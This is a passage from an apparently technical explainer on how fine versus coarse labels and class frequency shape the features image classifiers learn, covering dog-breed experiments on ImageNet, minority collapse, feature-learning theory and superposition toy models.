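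They then tested whether each network could recognise photographs of something outside its training classes, a task called *out-of-distribution detection*. A detection method scores how unfamiliar each photograph seems, and the AUC measures how well these scores separate unfamiliar photographs from familiar ones. The familiar photographs were new pictures of the 100 dog classes used in training, and the unfamiliar ones came from the 26 dog classes left out.

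For the network with one dog label, 15 detection methods had AUCs between 50% and 53%, where guessing gives 50%. For the network with separate labels, 13 of the 15 were above 70%, and one of the other two was less than a point below. A plot of the networks' features, reduced to two dimensions, showed a similar difference. With one label, all the dogs formed a single cloud, while with separate labels, the trained breeds formed clusters and most of the unfamiliar breeds fell in the gaps between them.

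Dogs made up about half of the photographs for the network with one dog label, four times their share in ImageNet-1k, yet the network still treated new breeds like old ones. A high frequency of dogs alone is therefore not enough to make a network sensitive to differences between breeds, at least as these methods measure sensitivity.

The comparison is confounded because the second network was also trained on 99 non-dog classes. The same problem affects a further test, in which the unfamiliar photographs showed objects other than dogs. The network trained only on dogs did much better (93% to 98%, against 62% to 82%), but it had been trained on no other objects, while the second network had been trained on 99 kinds.

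Long and colleagues ran a better-controlled version on the whole of ImageNet-1k, keeping the images the same and merging every class into its parent in the hierarchy. Detection of unfamiliar photographs became worse on every collection they tried. A linear probe trained on the network's features to separate familiar from unfamiliar photographs also did worse after the merging. Since a probe can use whatever the features contain, this suggests the features themselves had lost information.

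They offer a theoretical account for a simple case. Suppose each class forms a round cloud of points with centre *μ*, and a linear classifier learns to separate *k* classes. The directions that matter are those in which the centres differ:

$$S = \mathrm{span}\{\mu_1 - \mu_2, \dots, \mu_{k-1} - \mu_k\}$$

Long and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about training, the classifier ends up ignoring every direction outside *S*. With *k* classes, *S* has at most *k* − 1 dimensions. Merging the breeds replaces 100 centres with one, so the classifier ignores differences between breeds unless they lie along a direction that also separates dogs from another class. Long coats, for instance, might still matter if they distinguished dogs from seals. The result concerns what the classifier's output depends on. They describe their extension to deep networks as conceptual.

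These results seem to conflict with the finding that AlexNet's features separate fine classes it was not trained to label. The conflict is stronger for one detection method because it uses the distance between a photograph's features and the nearest features from training, much as Huh and colleagues did. Its AUC on unfamiliar breeds was 50.3% when all dogs shared one label and 75.4% when they had separate labels.

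But the two tests measure different things. Features can place one pug near other pugs, which is enough for the AlexNet test, without placing an unfamiliar breed far from all the familiar ones, as the other test requires. The AlexNet result is also an average over 935 classes, most of which are not dogs, and some of those other classes may be much easier to separate than breeds. A linear probe trained to identify the breed from the features of the network with one dog label would test directly whether those features distinguish breeds, but Long and colleagues don't report one.

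### What broad labels do to the concept of a dog

Fine labels help a network tell dog breeds apart, but broad labels may give it a clearer concept of dogs in general. *Learning Hierarchical Visual Representations in Deep Neural Networks Using Hierarchical Linguistic Labels* (2018) compares networks trained on narrow labels, such as "Dalmatian", with networks trained on everyday labels, such as "dog", or on both. Everyday labels led to representations that better captured how categories nest and came closer to people's preference for generalising from examples at the everyday level.

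*Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) describes networks trained on ImageNet photographs with a few very broad labels. To make the labels, the researchers took an already trained network, such as CLIP, computed the main directions in which its features vary across the photographs, and used these to define new classes. Training on very coarse labels made the networks' representations more similar to people's. Because CLIP learned from captions, labels based on it could carry some information about human categories, but the researchers saw similar trends with broad labels from WordNet.

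These findings are compatible with the accuracy results, because a representation can match the broad categories people use and still lack the detail needed to name a breed. Similarly, in the test on living things, the network with 21,843 labels had useful features but, until fine-tuning rearranged them, did worse than a network trained on the broad question.

None of these studies counted dog detectors, and a count is hard to infer from their results. The number of detectors can change while accuracy stays the same, as happened when Zhou and colleagues randomly mixed the units of a scene network. The linear probes on the vision transformer come closest to measuring features, and their results support the claim that finer labels leave more fine detail in a form that a later layer can use. They don't show whether that detail sits in more units, in different units or in the same units combined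 differently.

Merging the breed labels into a single dog label could even raise the count of dog units, because Network Dissection can miss units that respond to only one breed. If training with the merged label replaced some of these units with general dog units, Network Dissection would count more dog units even though the network had learned less about dogs. Units that detect snouts, fur or head direction are useful with either set of labels and might hardly change. A comparison of the two networks would therefore need separate counts of units for breeds, dog parts and dogs in general.

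## What changes when a class has fewer images?

Instead of merging labels, researchers can keep the classes and remove photographs. If they shrink every class by the same factor, the network sees fewer different examples of each class, but each class keeps its share of the loss. If they shrink only one class, the network sees fewer different examples of it, and mistakes on it also count less because the class adds fewer terms to the loss.

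### Cutting every class equally

Huh and colleagues trained AlexNets on ImageNet-1k with 1,000, 500, 250, 125 or 50 images per class, then fine-tuned them on the same transfer tasks they used for merged labels. The score for finding objects in PASCAL photographs was 58.3 with 1,000 images per class, 57.0 with 500 and 54.6 with 250. Accuracy on ImageNet's own thousand classes fell faster than the transfer scores.

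The cuts were larger than these labels suggest. The network labeled "1,000" images per class was trained on the full set of 1.28 million images, so the network with 500 per class was trained on about 61% fewer images, not 50% fewer.

In a second experiment, Huh and colleagues trained two networks on the same total number of images. One was trained on all thousand classes with few images each, and the other on fewer, randomly chosen classes with 1,000 images each.

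| Classes × images per class | Total images | Finding objects (PASCAL) | Naming scenes (SUN) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full training set | 1.28 million | 58.3 | 52.2 |
| 1,000 × 500 | 500,000 | 57.0 | 49.7 |
| 500 × 1,000 | 500,000 | 57.1 | 50.6 |
| 1,000 × 250 | 250,000 | 52.5 | 46.7 |
| 250 × 1,000 | 250,000 | 54.8 | 45.7 |
| 1,000 × 125 | 125,000 | 49.8 | 42.3 |
| 125 × 1,000 | 125,000 | 50.6 | 42.2 |

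The total number of images matters much more than how they are divided. Networks pretrained on about a tenth of the full set lost roughly half of what pretraining adds on PASCAL and 60% of what it adds on SUN. Huh and colleagues rightly stress that the first cut in images reduced performance only slightly, but later cuts reduced it substantially.

They also conclude that fewer classes with more images each are very slightly better for finding objects. The largest gap in favour of this, 54.8 against 52.5, is doubtful because the paper elsewhere gives 54.6 instead of 52.5 for what appears to be the same arrangement, a thousand classes with 250 images each. With 54.6, the gap almost disappears. Neither arrangement scores consistently better on SUN.

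The two networks in each pair also had about the same share of dog photographs, because choosing classes at random keeps dogs at about 12% on average. In the last pair, one network had 118 breeds with 125 images each (14,750 dog photographs), and the other had about 15 breeds with 1,000 images each (about 15,000). The number of dog classes differed by a factor of about eight, while the number of dog photographs was nearly the same. Counting the dog units in these two networks would give good evidence of whether classes or images produce them, but Huh and colleagues measured only transfer.

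They also tested the extreme case of no images by removing every ImageNet class that matches one of PASCAL's 20 kinds of object, which left 771 classes. PASCAL has a class for dogs, so the removed classes presumably include all the breeds. After fine-tuning on PASCAL, this network scored 57.8, against 58.3 for one trained on the full set. Features learned from other classes evidently worked nearly as well. But the score is an average over 20 kinds of object, so a 10-point loss on dogs alone would lower it by only half a point. Fine-tuning also included PASCAL's dog images, so the result doesn't show whether the network had any dog units beforehand.

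### A model of unequal classes

Equal cuts leave every class's share of the loss unchanged. To study what happens when the shares differ, Fang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, simplified the network until they could analyse it mathematically. The Layer-Peeled Model keeps the last layer and replaces everything below it with free choice: each training image *i* of class *k* can have any features $h_{k,i}$, provided that the features are not too large on average. Training then amounts to solving

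$$\min_{W,H}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i=1}^{n_k} \ell(W h_{k,i},\, y_k)$$

Here *ℓ* is the cross-entropy loss, $n_k$ is the number of images in class *k*, *N* is the total across classes, and $w_k$ is the last layer's list of weights for class *k*, which the paper calls that class's classifier. The squared length of $w_k$, averaged over the classes, can be at most $E_W$. The squared length of the features, averaged first within each class and then over the classes, can be at most $E_H$. Without these limits, the loss could keep falling as the weights and features grew. The limits stand in for *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights that engineers commonly add to the loss.

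When all classes are the same size, the solution gives all images of a class identical features, which point in the same direction as the class's weights. Every pair of classes is equally far apart, at an angle of about 96° with ten classes and just over 90° with a thousand. Two kinds of schnauzer are as far apart as a schnauzer and a teapot, because the model doesn't represent what the photographs look like. Earlier researchers had found this pattern, called *neural collapse*, in real networks trained on balanced data.

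Fang and colleagues then divided the classes into large (majority) and small (minority) classes. The imbalance ratio *R* is the number of images in a majority class divided by the number in a minority class. As *R* rises, the minority classes' weights point in increasingly similar directions. Beyond a certain ratio they coincide, which Fang and colleagues call *minority collapse*. For any image, the network then gives all the minority classes the same probability, so it can't tell them apart.

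Suppose there are five majority and five minority classes, and each majority class has *R* times as many images as each minority class. If a network can't separate the minority classes, its loss on their images averages at least log 5, or about 1.6. When *R* is 1, half the images belong to those classes, so the failure adds about 0.8 to the overall average loss. When *R* is 1,000, they make up only 0.1% of the images, and the failure adds about 0.0016. Since the weights and features can only be so large, the network then lowers the average loss more by using them to separate the majority classes than the minority classes.

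Fang and colleagues proved that the weights converge as *R* goes to infinity, but they showed only numerically that the weights coincide at a finite ratio. This threshold is lower when the limits are tighter or when there are fewer minority classes.

Only a class's share of the images, $n_k/N$, matters in this model. Cutting every class to a tenth of its images would leave the solution unchanged, yet the AlexNets lost much of their ability to transfer when trained on fewer images. The model therefore describes the effect of a class's share of the loss but omits the variety of the photographs.

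### Minority collapse in trained networks

Fang and colleagues tested the prediction on two kinds of convolutional network, VGG and ResNet18, using CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing. Each dataset has ten classes. The researchers kept all the images in three, five or seven classes (5,000 per class in CIFAR-10 and 6,000 in FashionMNIST) and removed some from the others. As predicted, the weights of the minority classes converged as *R* rose. For VGG13 on CIFAR-10, they coincided at very nearly the predicted ratio.

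ResNet18's minority weights coincided only at extreme ratios. With seven majority classes, this happened at a ratio of 5,000 on CIFAR-10, which in this design leaves one training image per minority class, and at 3,000 on FashionMNIST, which leaves two.

Another experiment kept the minority classes at five or six images each and varied only the size of the majority classes. In one version the majority classes also had five or six images each, and in the other they had a thousand times as many. Accuracy on the minority classes was lower in the second version. A class's share of the training set can therefore matter even when its number of images stays the same.

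*Oversampling* repeats each minority image several times during training, which raises the class's share of the loss without adding new pictures. On FashionMNIST with a ratio of 1,000, oversampling raised VGG11's accuracy on five minority classes from 20% to 57%. Both results used the same six pictures per class, so the low weight of those classes in the loss had caused much of the earlier drop in accuracy. The benefit was much smaller for ResNet18 with three minority classes, where accuracy rose only from 5.5% to 8.1%.

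These gains somewhat overstate the benefit of oversampling. Fang and colleagues report the best of four oversampling rates, chosen by test accuracy, and one of the four was no oversampling, so the method could not appear to lower accuracy. Repeating each image 1,000 times, which would give the classes equal weight in the loss, was never the best choice, so past some point extra copies can't replace different images.

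### How large a ratio does collapse need?

*Imbalance Trouble* (Thrampoulidis, Kini and colleagues, 2022) argues that minority collapse depends on the penalty on large weights. The paper studies a similar model in which this penalty shrinks towards zero. In the model's solution, the network classifies every training image correctly, with the same margin for large and small classes. Before scaling, an image's score is 1 − 1/*k* for its own class and −1/*k* for every other class, where *k* is the number of classes.

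The scores don't depend on the imbalance, but the weights and features that produce them do. When half the classes are minorities, the cosine of the angle between two minority classes' weights is

$$\cos(w, w') = \frac{R-7}{R-7+2k\left(2+\sqrt{(R+1)/2}\right)}$$

This is always below 1, so without a penalty the weights do not coincide at any finite ratio. Majority classes also have weight vectors with larger norms than minority classes do, which tends to raise the majority classes' scores. The table applies the paper's formulas to ten classes and to a rough version of ImageNet-1k, in which half the classes have 1,300 images and half have 732.

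| Classes | Imbalance ratio | Angle between minority weights | Length of majority weights relative to minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 96° | 1.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 88° | 1.6 |
| 10 | 100 | 70° | 2.4 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 48° | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 1.8 | 90° | 1.2 |

With a penalty of strength *λ*, collapse is possible, but only above a minimum ratio. If a fraction *ρ* of the classes are minorities with one image each, Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that it requires

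$$R > \frac{\frac{1}{2k\lambda}-\rho}{1-\rho}$$

For ten classes, three of them minorities, the minimum ratio for collapse is about 14 when *λ* is 0.005 and about 142 when *λ* is 0.0005. Collapse can start at a much higher ratio. They read the experiments of Fang and colleagues as showing that it took a ratio of about 100 with a weight decay of 0.005 and more than 1,000 with a weight decay of 0.0005. The comparison is loose because the penalty in the model doesn't correspond exactly to weight decay in a network.

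The two papers are less opposed than they may seem, since they disagree mostly about which case is typical. Fang and colleagues also found that collapse began at a lower imbalance with more weight decay, and they point out that even with a little weight decay, collapse still happens if the imbalance is large enough. Thrampoulidis and colleagues consider networks trained until they make no errors on the training images, which rules out collapse by definition.

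A later theoretical paper, *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data* (Hong and Ling, 2023), derives an exact threshold for a version of the model that penalises the features of every image. It also shows that, for a fixed ratio between class sizes, imbalance has less effect as all the classes grow. A ratio of 100 should therefore do less harm between classes of 100,000 and 1,000 images than between classes of 500 and 5.

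Liu (2024), in *The Exploration of Neural Collapse under Imbalanced Data*, analyses squared error instead of cross-entropy, which gives a simpler rule. In the version without a constant term in the last layer, class *k* keeps its own direction only if

$$n_k > N^2 \lambda_W \lambda_H$$

where $\lambda_W$ and $\lambda_H$ are the penalties on weights and features. Otherwise, both its weights and its features shrink to zero. With ImageNet-1k's class sizes and equal penalties, the smallest class would disappear at a penalty of about 0.000021 and the largest at about 0.000028. Only within this narrow range would the model keep some classes and lose others because of their size.

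The largest ratio between class sizes in ImageNet-1k is 1,300 images to 732, far below any at which these networks collapsed. In the table, this ratio changes the angle between the weights of small classes by about a hundredth of a degree from the balanced case. The weights of the largest classes would be about 15% longer than those of the smallest. That favours dogs only if the dog classes are larger than average, and most classes already have the maximum size. Minority collapse therefore can't explain why networks trained on ImageNet-1k have so many dog units.

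It could matter for ImageNet-21k, whose classes are far more uneven in size, or in an experiment that cut each of the 118 dog breeds to 11 images while leaving the other classes at 1,300, a ratio of about 118 to 1. But the theory doesn't account for traits that breeds share, such as fur and snouts, so its predictions would be the same for 118 unrelated objects. Those shared traits might preserve a feature for dogs in general even when no breed has many images.

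### The features or the final classifier?

Minority collapse concerns the weights of the last layer, while most of the dog units that researchers have counted are in earlier layers. Accuracy on a small class may be poor because the features from the earlier layers don't distinguish the class, or because they do but the last layer favors larger classes. One way to check is to train the whole network on the unequal classes, then freeze the features and retrain only the last layer on equal numbers of images per class. If accuracy on the small classes recovers, the features already contained the information needed to distinguish them.

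The last layer may contribute to errors on small classes, because its weights are longer for majority classes. When a new image lies between a large class and a small one, longer weights tend to favour the large class. Rescaling the weights could correct this without changing the features. Thrampoulidis and colleagues note that Kang and colleagues observed the difference in length in *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2020), before there was a formula for it.

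Their own experiments show how badly a network can classify small classes even without collapse. They trained ResNet-18 on three ten-class datasets, making half the classes smaller than the rest while keeping each training set at 25,250 images. At a ratio of 100, the large classes had 5,000 images each and the small ones had 50. The figures are errors on new images.

| Ratio | CIFAR-10, large classes | CIFAR-10, small classes | FashionMNIST, small classes | MNIST digits, small classes |
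|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 14% | 7% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 11% | 41% | 15% | 1.4% |
| 10 | 11% | 59% | 18% | 1.9% |
| 100 | 10% | 98% | 29% | 6.2% |

The networks classified all their training images correctly, including those from the small classes, so the small classes' weights can't have been identical. On CIFAR-10 at a ratio of 100, the network classified only 2% of new images from those classes correctly. Random guessing would get 10%, so the network must have assigned most of them to the large classes. This is compatible with a biased last layer, but also with features that fit the 50 training images in a small class and carry over poorly to new ones.

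All three datasets had the same class sizes, but the error at the highest ratio ranged from 6% to 98%. The effect of having few images in a class therefore depends heavily on the images themselves. Handwritten digits may vary less than photographs of animals and vehicles, so that 50 examples cover most of what the network has to learn.

There is some evidence that the features are worse too. Thrampoulidis and colleagues found that their theory predicted the weights in trained networks better than the features, and that the features of small classes fit the theory worst. Cutting every class equally gives more direct evidence about variety. Huh and colleagues replaced AlexNet's last layer with a new one to classify SUN scenes, so a bias in the old layer could not have caused the lower scores. Having fewer images in every class must have made the layers below less useful, even after fine-tuning.

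Oversampling raised VGG11's accuracy on small classes from 20% to 57%. Because oversampling changes the training of the whole network, this result doesn't show whether the gain came from better features, a last layer less biased against small classes, or both.

### Removing the images behind a concept

Accuracy and transfer are weak evidence of whether a network still learns a particular concept when it sees fewer examples of it. Konz, Godfrey and colleagues tested this more directly in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023). They trained ResNet-18s on a random 10% of ImageNet, about 128 images per class, and used linear probes to look for two concepts in the hidden layers: snakes, which cover 17 ImageNet classes, and the boundary between a finely detailed area and a smooth one, such as fur against a plain background.

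A method called TRAK estimates how much each training image contributed to a prediction without retraining the network for every image. Applying it to the probes' predictions and averaging the results gave each training image a score for each concept. In an early layer, the images with high scores for "snake" had textures common in snakes, while in deeper layers the high-scoring images showed whole snakes.

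In the main experiment, Konz and colleagues removed the 100, 1,000 or 10,000 highest-scoring images for a concept, retrained the networks without them, and trained new probes on one of the later layers. The probes' accuracy did not change for either concept, even when 10,000 images (about 8% of the training set) were missing. The same was true of *sparse* probes, which can use only a limited number of units. The researchers conclude that networks learn a concept from many images and don't depend on a few special ones.

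The sparse probes come closer to a count of detectors than ordinary probes do, because they test whether a few units are enough to recognise the concept. They were much less accurate than ordinary probes, so much of the information about snakes was spread over more units. The images that scored highest and lowest on these probes mostly had a honeycomb-like texture resembling scales. Images of other things may therefore have helped to form the units that recognise snakes. If so, the network had more relevant training than the number of snake photographs suggests.

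The result is weaker evidence about frequency than it first appears, because the paper's main text doesn't give the number of snake photographs among the 10,000 images removed. The training set had only about 2,187 snake photographs, so at least 7,800 of the removed images showed something else. If nearly all the snake photographs were removed, the network learned features that separate snakes without seeing many, which would be remarkable. If most remained, the experiment hardly changed how often snakes appeared.

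The researchers also trained the probes on the full set of snake photographs, including any they had removed from the network's training. The probes could therefore find a combination of features that separates snakes even if the network had never used it to do so. Small changes would also have been hard to see, because the test set had 170 images for snakes and 20 for the boundary concept, where each image counts for five percentage points.

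## Why would a category with more classes or images get more features?

Breed labels lead a network to keep differences between dogs that it could ignore if all dogs shared one label, and a class with few images adds little to the loss. Neither finding explains how extra dog features arise in the middle of the network, where no label applies directly. They could arise because the labels determine which features lower the loss, or because a layer with a limited number of units may have no room for features that lower it only slightly.

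### What the labels reward

During training, each weight changes in proportion to the loss's gradient, which measures how much the loss would change if the weight changed slightly. At the output the gradient is simple. If $s_j$ is the score of class *j*, $p_j$ its softmax probability and *y* the correct class, then

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s_j} = p_j - \mathbb{1}[j = y]$$

where the last term is 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others. A unit *u* in the last hidden layer, with activation $a_u$, contributes to the score of class *j* through a weight $w_{j,u}$. Raising its activation therefore lowers the loss at the rate

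$$-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial a_u} = w_{y,u} - \sum_j p_j\, w_{j,u}$$

The weights that feed into the unit change in proportion to this rate, so an image does almost nothing to strengthen the unit when the rate is close to 0.

Suppose the image shows a pug, and the network already gives 99% of its probability to dogs. If the network has breed labels, it spreads that 99% evenly over the 118 breeds. Suppose also that one unit responds to all dogs and another responds only to pugs, and that each has a weight of 1 to the classes it indicates and 0 to the rest.

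| Unit | Rate with one dog label | Rate with 118 breed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Responds to all dogs | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Responds only to pugs | 0.01 | 0.99 |

With one dog label, both units raise the dog score, which can gain only the missing 1% of the probability. With breed labels, the general dog unit raises all 118 breed scores equally, so together they can also gain only that 1%. The pug unit raises the pug score, which has less than 1% of the probability and can therefore gain more than 99%. As the probability of "dog" approaches 1, three of the four rates fall to 0, but the pug unit's rate with breed labels stays high until the network can tell pugs from other breeds.

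The number of images also matters, because training adds up the gradients of all images. With 1,300 pug photographs, the rates for the pug unit sum to about 1,289 with breed labels and 13 with one dog label. Doubling the photographs doubles both sums. At this stage, a network with one dog label would need about 99 times as many pugs to match the effect of the breed labels, and training on them would bring the probability of "dog" even closer to 1. More images therefore strengthen features that help predict the existing labels, but they are much less effective than a new label at strengthening other features.

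Early in training the difference is much smaller. An untrained network with the breeds merged has 883 classes and gives "dog" a probability of roughly 1/883, so any feature that helps recognise some dogs lowers the loss, even one that responds only to pugs. How far the pug feature develops depends on how soon other features make it unnecessary.

### A race between common and rare features

Hong and colleagues analysed this race mathematically to explain why fine labels had improved accuracy in their experiments. In their model, an image consists of *P* patches, each a list of *d* numbers. There are two broad classes, + and −, which could be dogs and cats, and each contains several subclasses, such as breeds. Every broad class has one common feature, and every subclass has one feature of its own. A patch that carries a feature **v** has the form

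$$\mathbf{x}_p = \alpha_p \mathbf{v} + \boldsymbol{\zeta}_p, \qquad \alpha_p \approx 1$$

where **ζ** is random noise. An *easy* image has about equal numbers of patches with the common feature and with the subclass feature, and its other patches contain only noise. A *hard* image lacks the common feature. It also has some distractions, namely a few patches with a faint trace of the other broad class's common feature and one patch with unusually strong noise. A close-up of a cat's fur, with no ears in view, would be a hard image of a cat.

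The network has two layers. Each class *c* has *m* units of its own, and its score is the sum of their responses to all the patches:

$$F_c(X) = \sum_{r=1}^{m}\sum_{p=1}^{P} \max\big(0,\ \mathbf{w}_{c,r}\cdot\mathbf{x}_p + b_{c,r}\big)$$

The researchers compare a network trained on the two broad labels with one trained on the subclass labels. For the second network, they use the highest score among each broad class's subclasses as the score for that broad class. They train both networks only on easy images.

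Their two theorems concern what happens as *d* grows. Here *o*(1) means a quantity that shrinks towards 0, and Ω(1) means one that stays above some fixed positive number. Let *y* be the correct broad class and *y′* the wrong one. After enough training with broad labels, with high probability,

$$P\big[F_y(X_{\text{easy}}) \le F_{y'}(X_{\text{easy}})\big] \le o(1), \qquad P\big[F_y(X_{\text{hard}}) \le F_{y'}(X_{\text{hard}})\big] \ge \Omega(1)$$

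So the network makes almost no mistakes on new easy images but misclassifies a fixed share of hard ones. If it is trained on subclass labels, the probability of a mistake is *o*(1) for both kinds.

The proof tracks individual units, a few of which happen to respond to each feature when training begins, with about the same number for every feature. Suppose a broad class has *k* subclasses. With broad labels, patches with the common feature are about *k* times as frequent as patches with any one subclass feature, so the units for the common feature strengthen about *k* times as fast. Once their response is on the order of log *d*, the loss is close to 0 and learning nearly stops. By then, the response to each subclass feature is at most on the order of (log *d*)/*k*, which is too weak to classify a hard image. With 118 dog breeds, the network would respond to a breed's own feature roughly 1%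 as strongly as to the common dog feature, ignoring constant factors.

With subclass labels, the units that belong to "pug" learn to raise the score for pugs alone. Within the pug images, the pug feature is as frequent as the common dog feature, so both strengthen at a similar speed. With either set of labels, how quickly a feature strengthens depends on how often it appears among the images of one *class*. Splitting the dogs into breeds makes a pug's face a frequent feature of its class without adding any photographs.

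More photographs do not remove the failure on hard images. Hong and colleagues' theoretical result for broad labels holds even when the network trains on new images at every step, for any number of steps polynomial in *d*. In this model, adding any realistic number of dog photographs under one label would not make the network learn the breeds.

### What the theorems depend on

This strong result relies on several assumptions, most importantly that all the training images are easy. A hard image of a pug lacks the common dog feature, so a network that relies on that feature gives "dog" a low probability, and the gradient again strengthens features specific to pugs. If even a few percent of the dog photographs were hard, training with a single dog label would still reinforce some breed features. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that training only on easy images exaggerates the bias. They suspect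 that real networks would often overfit before learning the rare features from a few hard images, but they leave this for later work.

The features are also orthogonal, so a unit tuned to one does not respond to any other. Real breeds differ mostly in their versions of traits that all dogs have, such as ears, coats and snouts. A network that learns to recognise dogs' ears will probably learn something about the difference between pointed and floppy ones, even if all dogs share a single label.

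The third assumption is about the number of subclasses, *k*. The strength of subclass features is at most about log *d*/*k*, so *k* must be at least a power of log *d* for them to disappear. With two or three breeds, a single label for all of them would not suppress the subclass features in this way. The positive result for fine labels requires *k* to be at most $d^{0.4}$, which excludes labels so fine that each subclass has very few images.

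Real networks lose less information about the original classes than the theorem implies. The AlexNet that Huh and colleagues trained on 127 merged labels kept much of the information that separates those classes, so the theory is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

It also explains little about the *number* of dog units. Training with broad labels changes how strongly the detectors for a breed respond, but the groups of units that respond to each feature are in place from the start. With subclass labels, a broad class with 118 subclasses has 118 × *m* units because each subclass has its own *m* units, including some for the common feature. In a real convolutional layer, all classes share the same units. To explain why dogs would take up more of a shared layer, we need a theory in which features compete for space.

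### More features than units

*Superposition* is the hypothesis that a layer stores more features than it has units by letting features share units. In a layer with *m* units, each feature corresponds to a direction in *m*-dimensional space. Only *m* directions can all be perpendicular to each other, but many more can be nearly perpendicular.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives an example in which two units represent three colours. Red is at (1, 0), green at (−1/2, √3/2) and blue at (−1/2, −√3/2), each 120° from the other two. To read a colour from the layer, we multiply the activations by that colour's coordinates and add the products. If only red is present, the activations are (1, 0), and the readings are 1 for red and −1/2 for green and blue. Setting negative readings to zero recovers red exactly. If red and green are both present, their readings drop to 1/2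 each. This error, called *interference*, occurs only when features appear together, so features that rarely appear can share units with little error.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built a small network to study when this happens. Its input is a list of *n* features. Feature *i* is 0 most of the time, and with probability $p_i$ it takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into *m* numbers, with *m* smaller than *n*, and then tries to reconstruct it:

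$$\mathbf{h} = W\mathbf{x}, \qquad \mathbf{x}' = \max(0,\ W^\top \mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b})$$

The loss weights the squared error of each feature by its importance $I_i$, which the researchers set by hand:

$$L = \sum_{\mathbf{x}} \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

A feature's importance is how much it would help with a task. Elhage and colleagues suggest that a floppy-ear detector could be among the most important features for an ImageNet network, because the network has to distinguish so many dogs.

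If the network omits feature *i*, its output for that feature is a constant. The best constant is the feature's average value, so the expected loss is the importance times the variance:

$$I_i\Big(p_i\,\mathbb{E}[x_i^2 \mid \text{present}] - p_i^2\,\mathbb{E}[x_i \mid \text{present}]^2\Big) \approx I_i\, p_i\, \mathbb{E}[x_i^2 \mid \text{present}]$$

For rare features the second term is negligible, so omitting a feature increases the loss by about its importance times its probability times its mean squared value when present. Omitting a feature that is twice as frequent and half as important increases the loss by about the same amount.

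### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose there are three equally important and independent features, present with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.05, and only two dimensions to store them. When a feature is present, its value lies between 0 and 1, with a mean of 1/2 and a mean square of 1/3, so omitting it adds *p*/3 − *p*²/4 to the expected squared error, where *p* is its probability.

The network can store two features in opposite directions along one dimension instead of omitting one. This causes no error when only one of the two is present. When both are present, each reconstruction is off by the smaller of the two values. The expected loss is a third of the product of their probabilities. The table compares the options, assuming directions of length 1 and no constant term for the features that the network stores.

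| Arrangement | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Omit the feature with probability 0.5 | 0.104 |
| Omit the feature with probability 0.2 | 0.057 |
| Omit the feature with probability 0.05 | 0.016 |
| 0.5 and 0.2 share a dimension | 0.033 |
| 0.5 and 0.05 share a dimension | 0.008 |
| 0.2 and 0.05 share a dimension | 0.003 |
| All three at 120° to each other | 0.018 |

If the three features could not share dimensions, the best option for a network with two dimensions would be to omit the rarest feature. Sharing is about five times better than omitting it. In the best arrangement, the most frequent feature has its own dimension and the two rarer ones share the other.

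Importance can reverse this. If the rarest feature is more than 19 times as important as each of the others, the lowest loss in the table comes from giving it its own dimension and making the two frequent features share one. This could help explain why the number of units for an object in the Places network correlated more strongly with the object's usefulness (0.84) than with its frequency. How much space a feature gets depends on both its importance and its frequency, so if usefulness varied more between objects than frequency did, it would predict more of the differences in the number of units.

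The example assumes that features appear independently. ImageNet's photographs mostly show one object, so a dog and a car seldom appear together, and their features could share space with almost no interference. Fur, eyes and ears do appear together. In experiments by Elhage and colleagues, small networks usually stored correlated features at right angles. When there was room for only one of two correlated features, the network stored their sum and lost the difference. An image classifier short of space might similarly learn one general dog feature instead of several specific ones, unless it needed the differences to predict the labels.

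### Changing only the frequency

Elhage and colleagues also tested what happens when only a feature's frequency changes. They stored five equally important features, each present 5% of the time, in two dimensions, and the features' directions formed a regular pentagon. Making one feature more frequent moved the other four away from it, which gave it more space, and making it rarer moved them closer. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the best arrangement changed abruptly. The four frequent features formed two opposite pairs, and the network no longer stored the rare one.

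In this toy model, frequency alone can determine whether a network represents a feature. The change is abrupt, so a modest difference in frequency could make a feature disappear if it is close to the threshold.

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, describe the competition in terms of *capacity*, the fraction of a dimension that a feature occupies. If $W_i$ is the direction that stores feature *i*, its capacity is

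$$C_i = \frac{(W_i \cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

A feature with a dimension to itself has a capacity of 1, and two features that point in opposite directions have a capacity of 1/2 each. The capacities cannot add up to more than the number of dimensions. The loss is lowest when a little more capacity would reduce it by the same amount for every feature that shares space. A feature gets a full dimension if more capacity would reduce the loss by more than that amount even when the feature's capacity is already 1. The network ignores a feature if even the first small amount of capacity would reduce the loss by less.

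They solved the problem exactly for a model that computes a weighted sum of squared inputs. If *v* is a feature's importance, *κ* measures how much its variation comes from rare, large values, and *λ* is a threshold that falls as the layer gets wider, then for *κ* above 3

$$\text{ignored if } v < \frac{2\lambda}{\kappa - 1}, \qquad \text{shared if } \frac{2\lambda}{\kappa - 1} < v < \lambda, \qquad \text{own dimension if } v > \lambda$$

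When *κ* is 21, features share space if their importance is between a tenth of the threshold and the threshold. When *κ* is 3 or less, no features share space. In a layer with three units and six features, five of them equally important, the sixth gets its own dimension whenever it is at least 2.5 times as important as the others, no matter how rarely it appears. But the model gives all features the same variance, so a rare feature has to be stronger when it appears. The result therefore shows the effect of importance more clearly than the effect of frequency.

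A feature's capacity can't exceed 1, or one dimension, however common the feature is. A layer's 15 dog units would therefore have to represent different features, such as snouts, coats and kinds of dog, each worth storing. Adding dog images or dog classes could increase the number of such features. More images raise the probability of every dog feature, so more of them exceed the threshold for being stored. Splitting dogs into breeds leaves the probabilities unchanged but raises the importance of features that separate breeds, as the gradient does for the pug unit.

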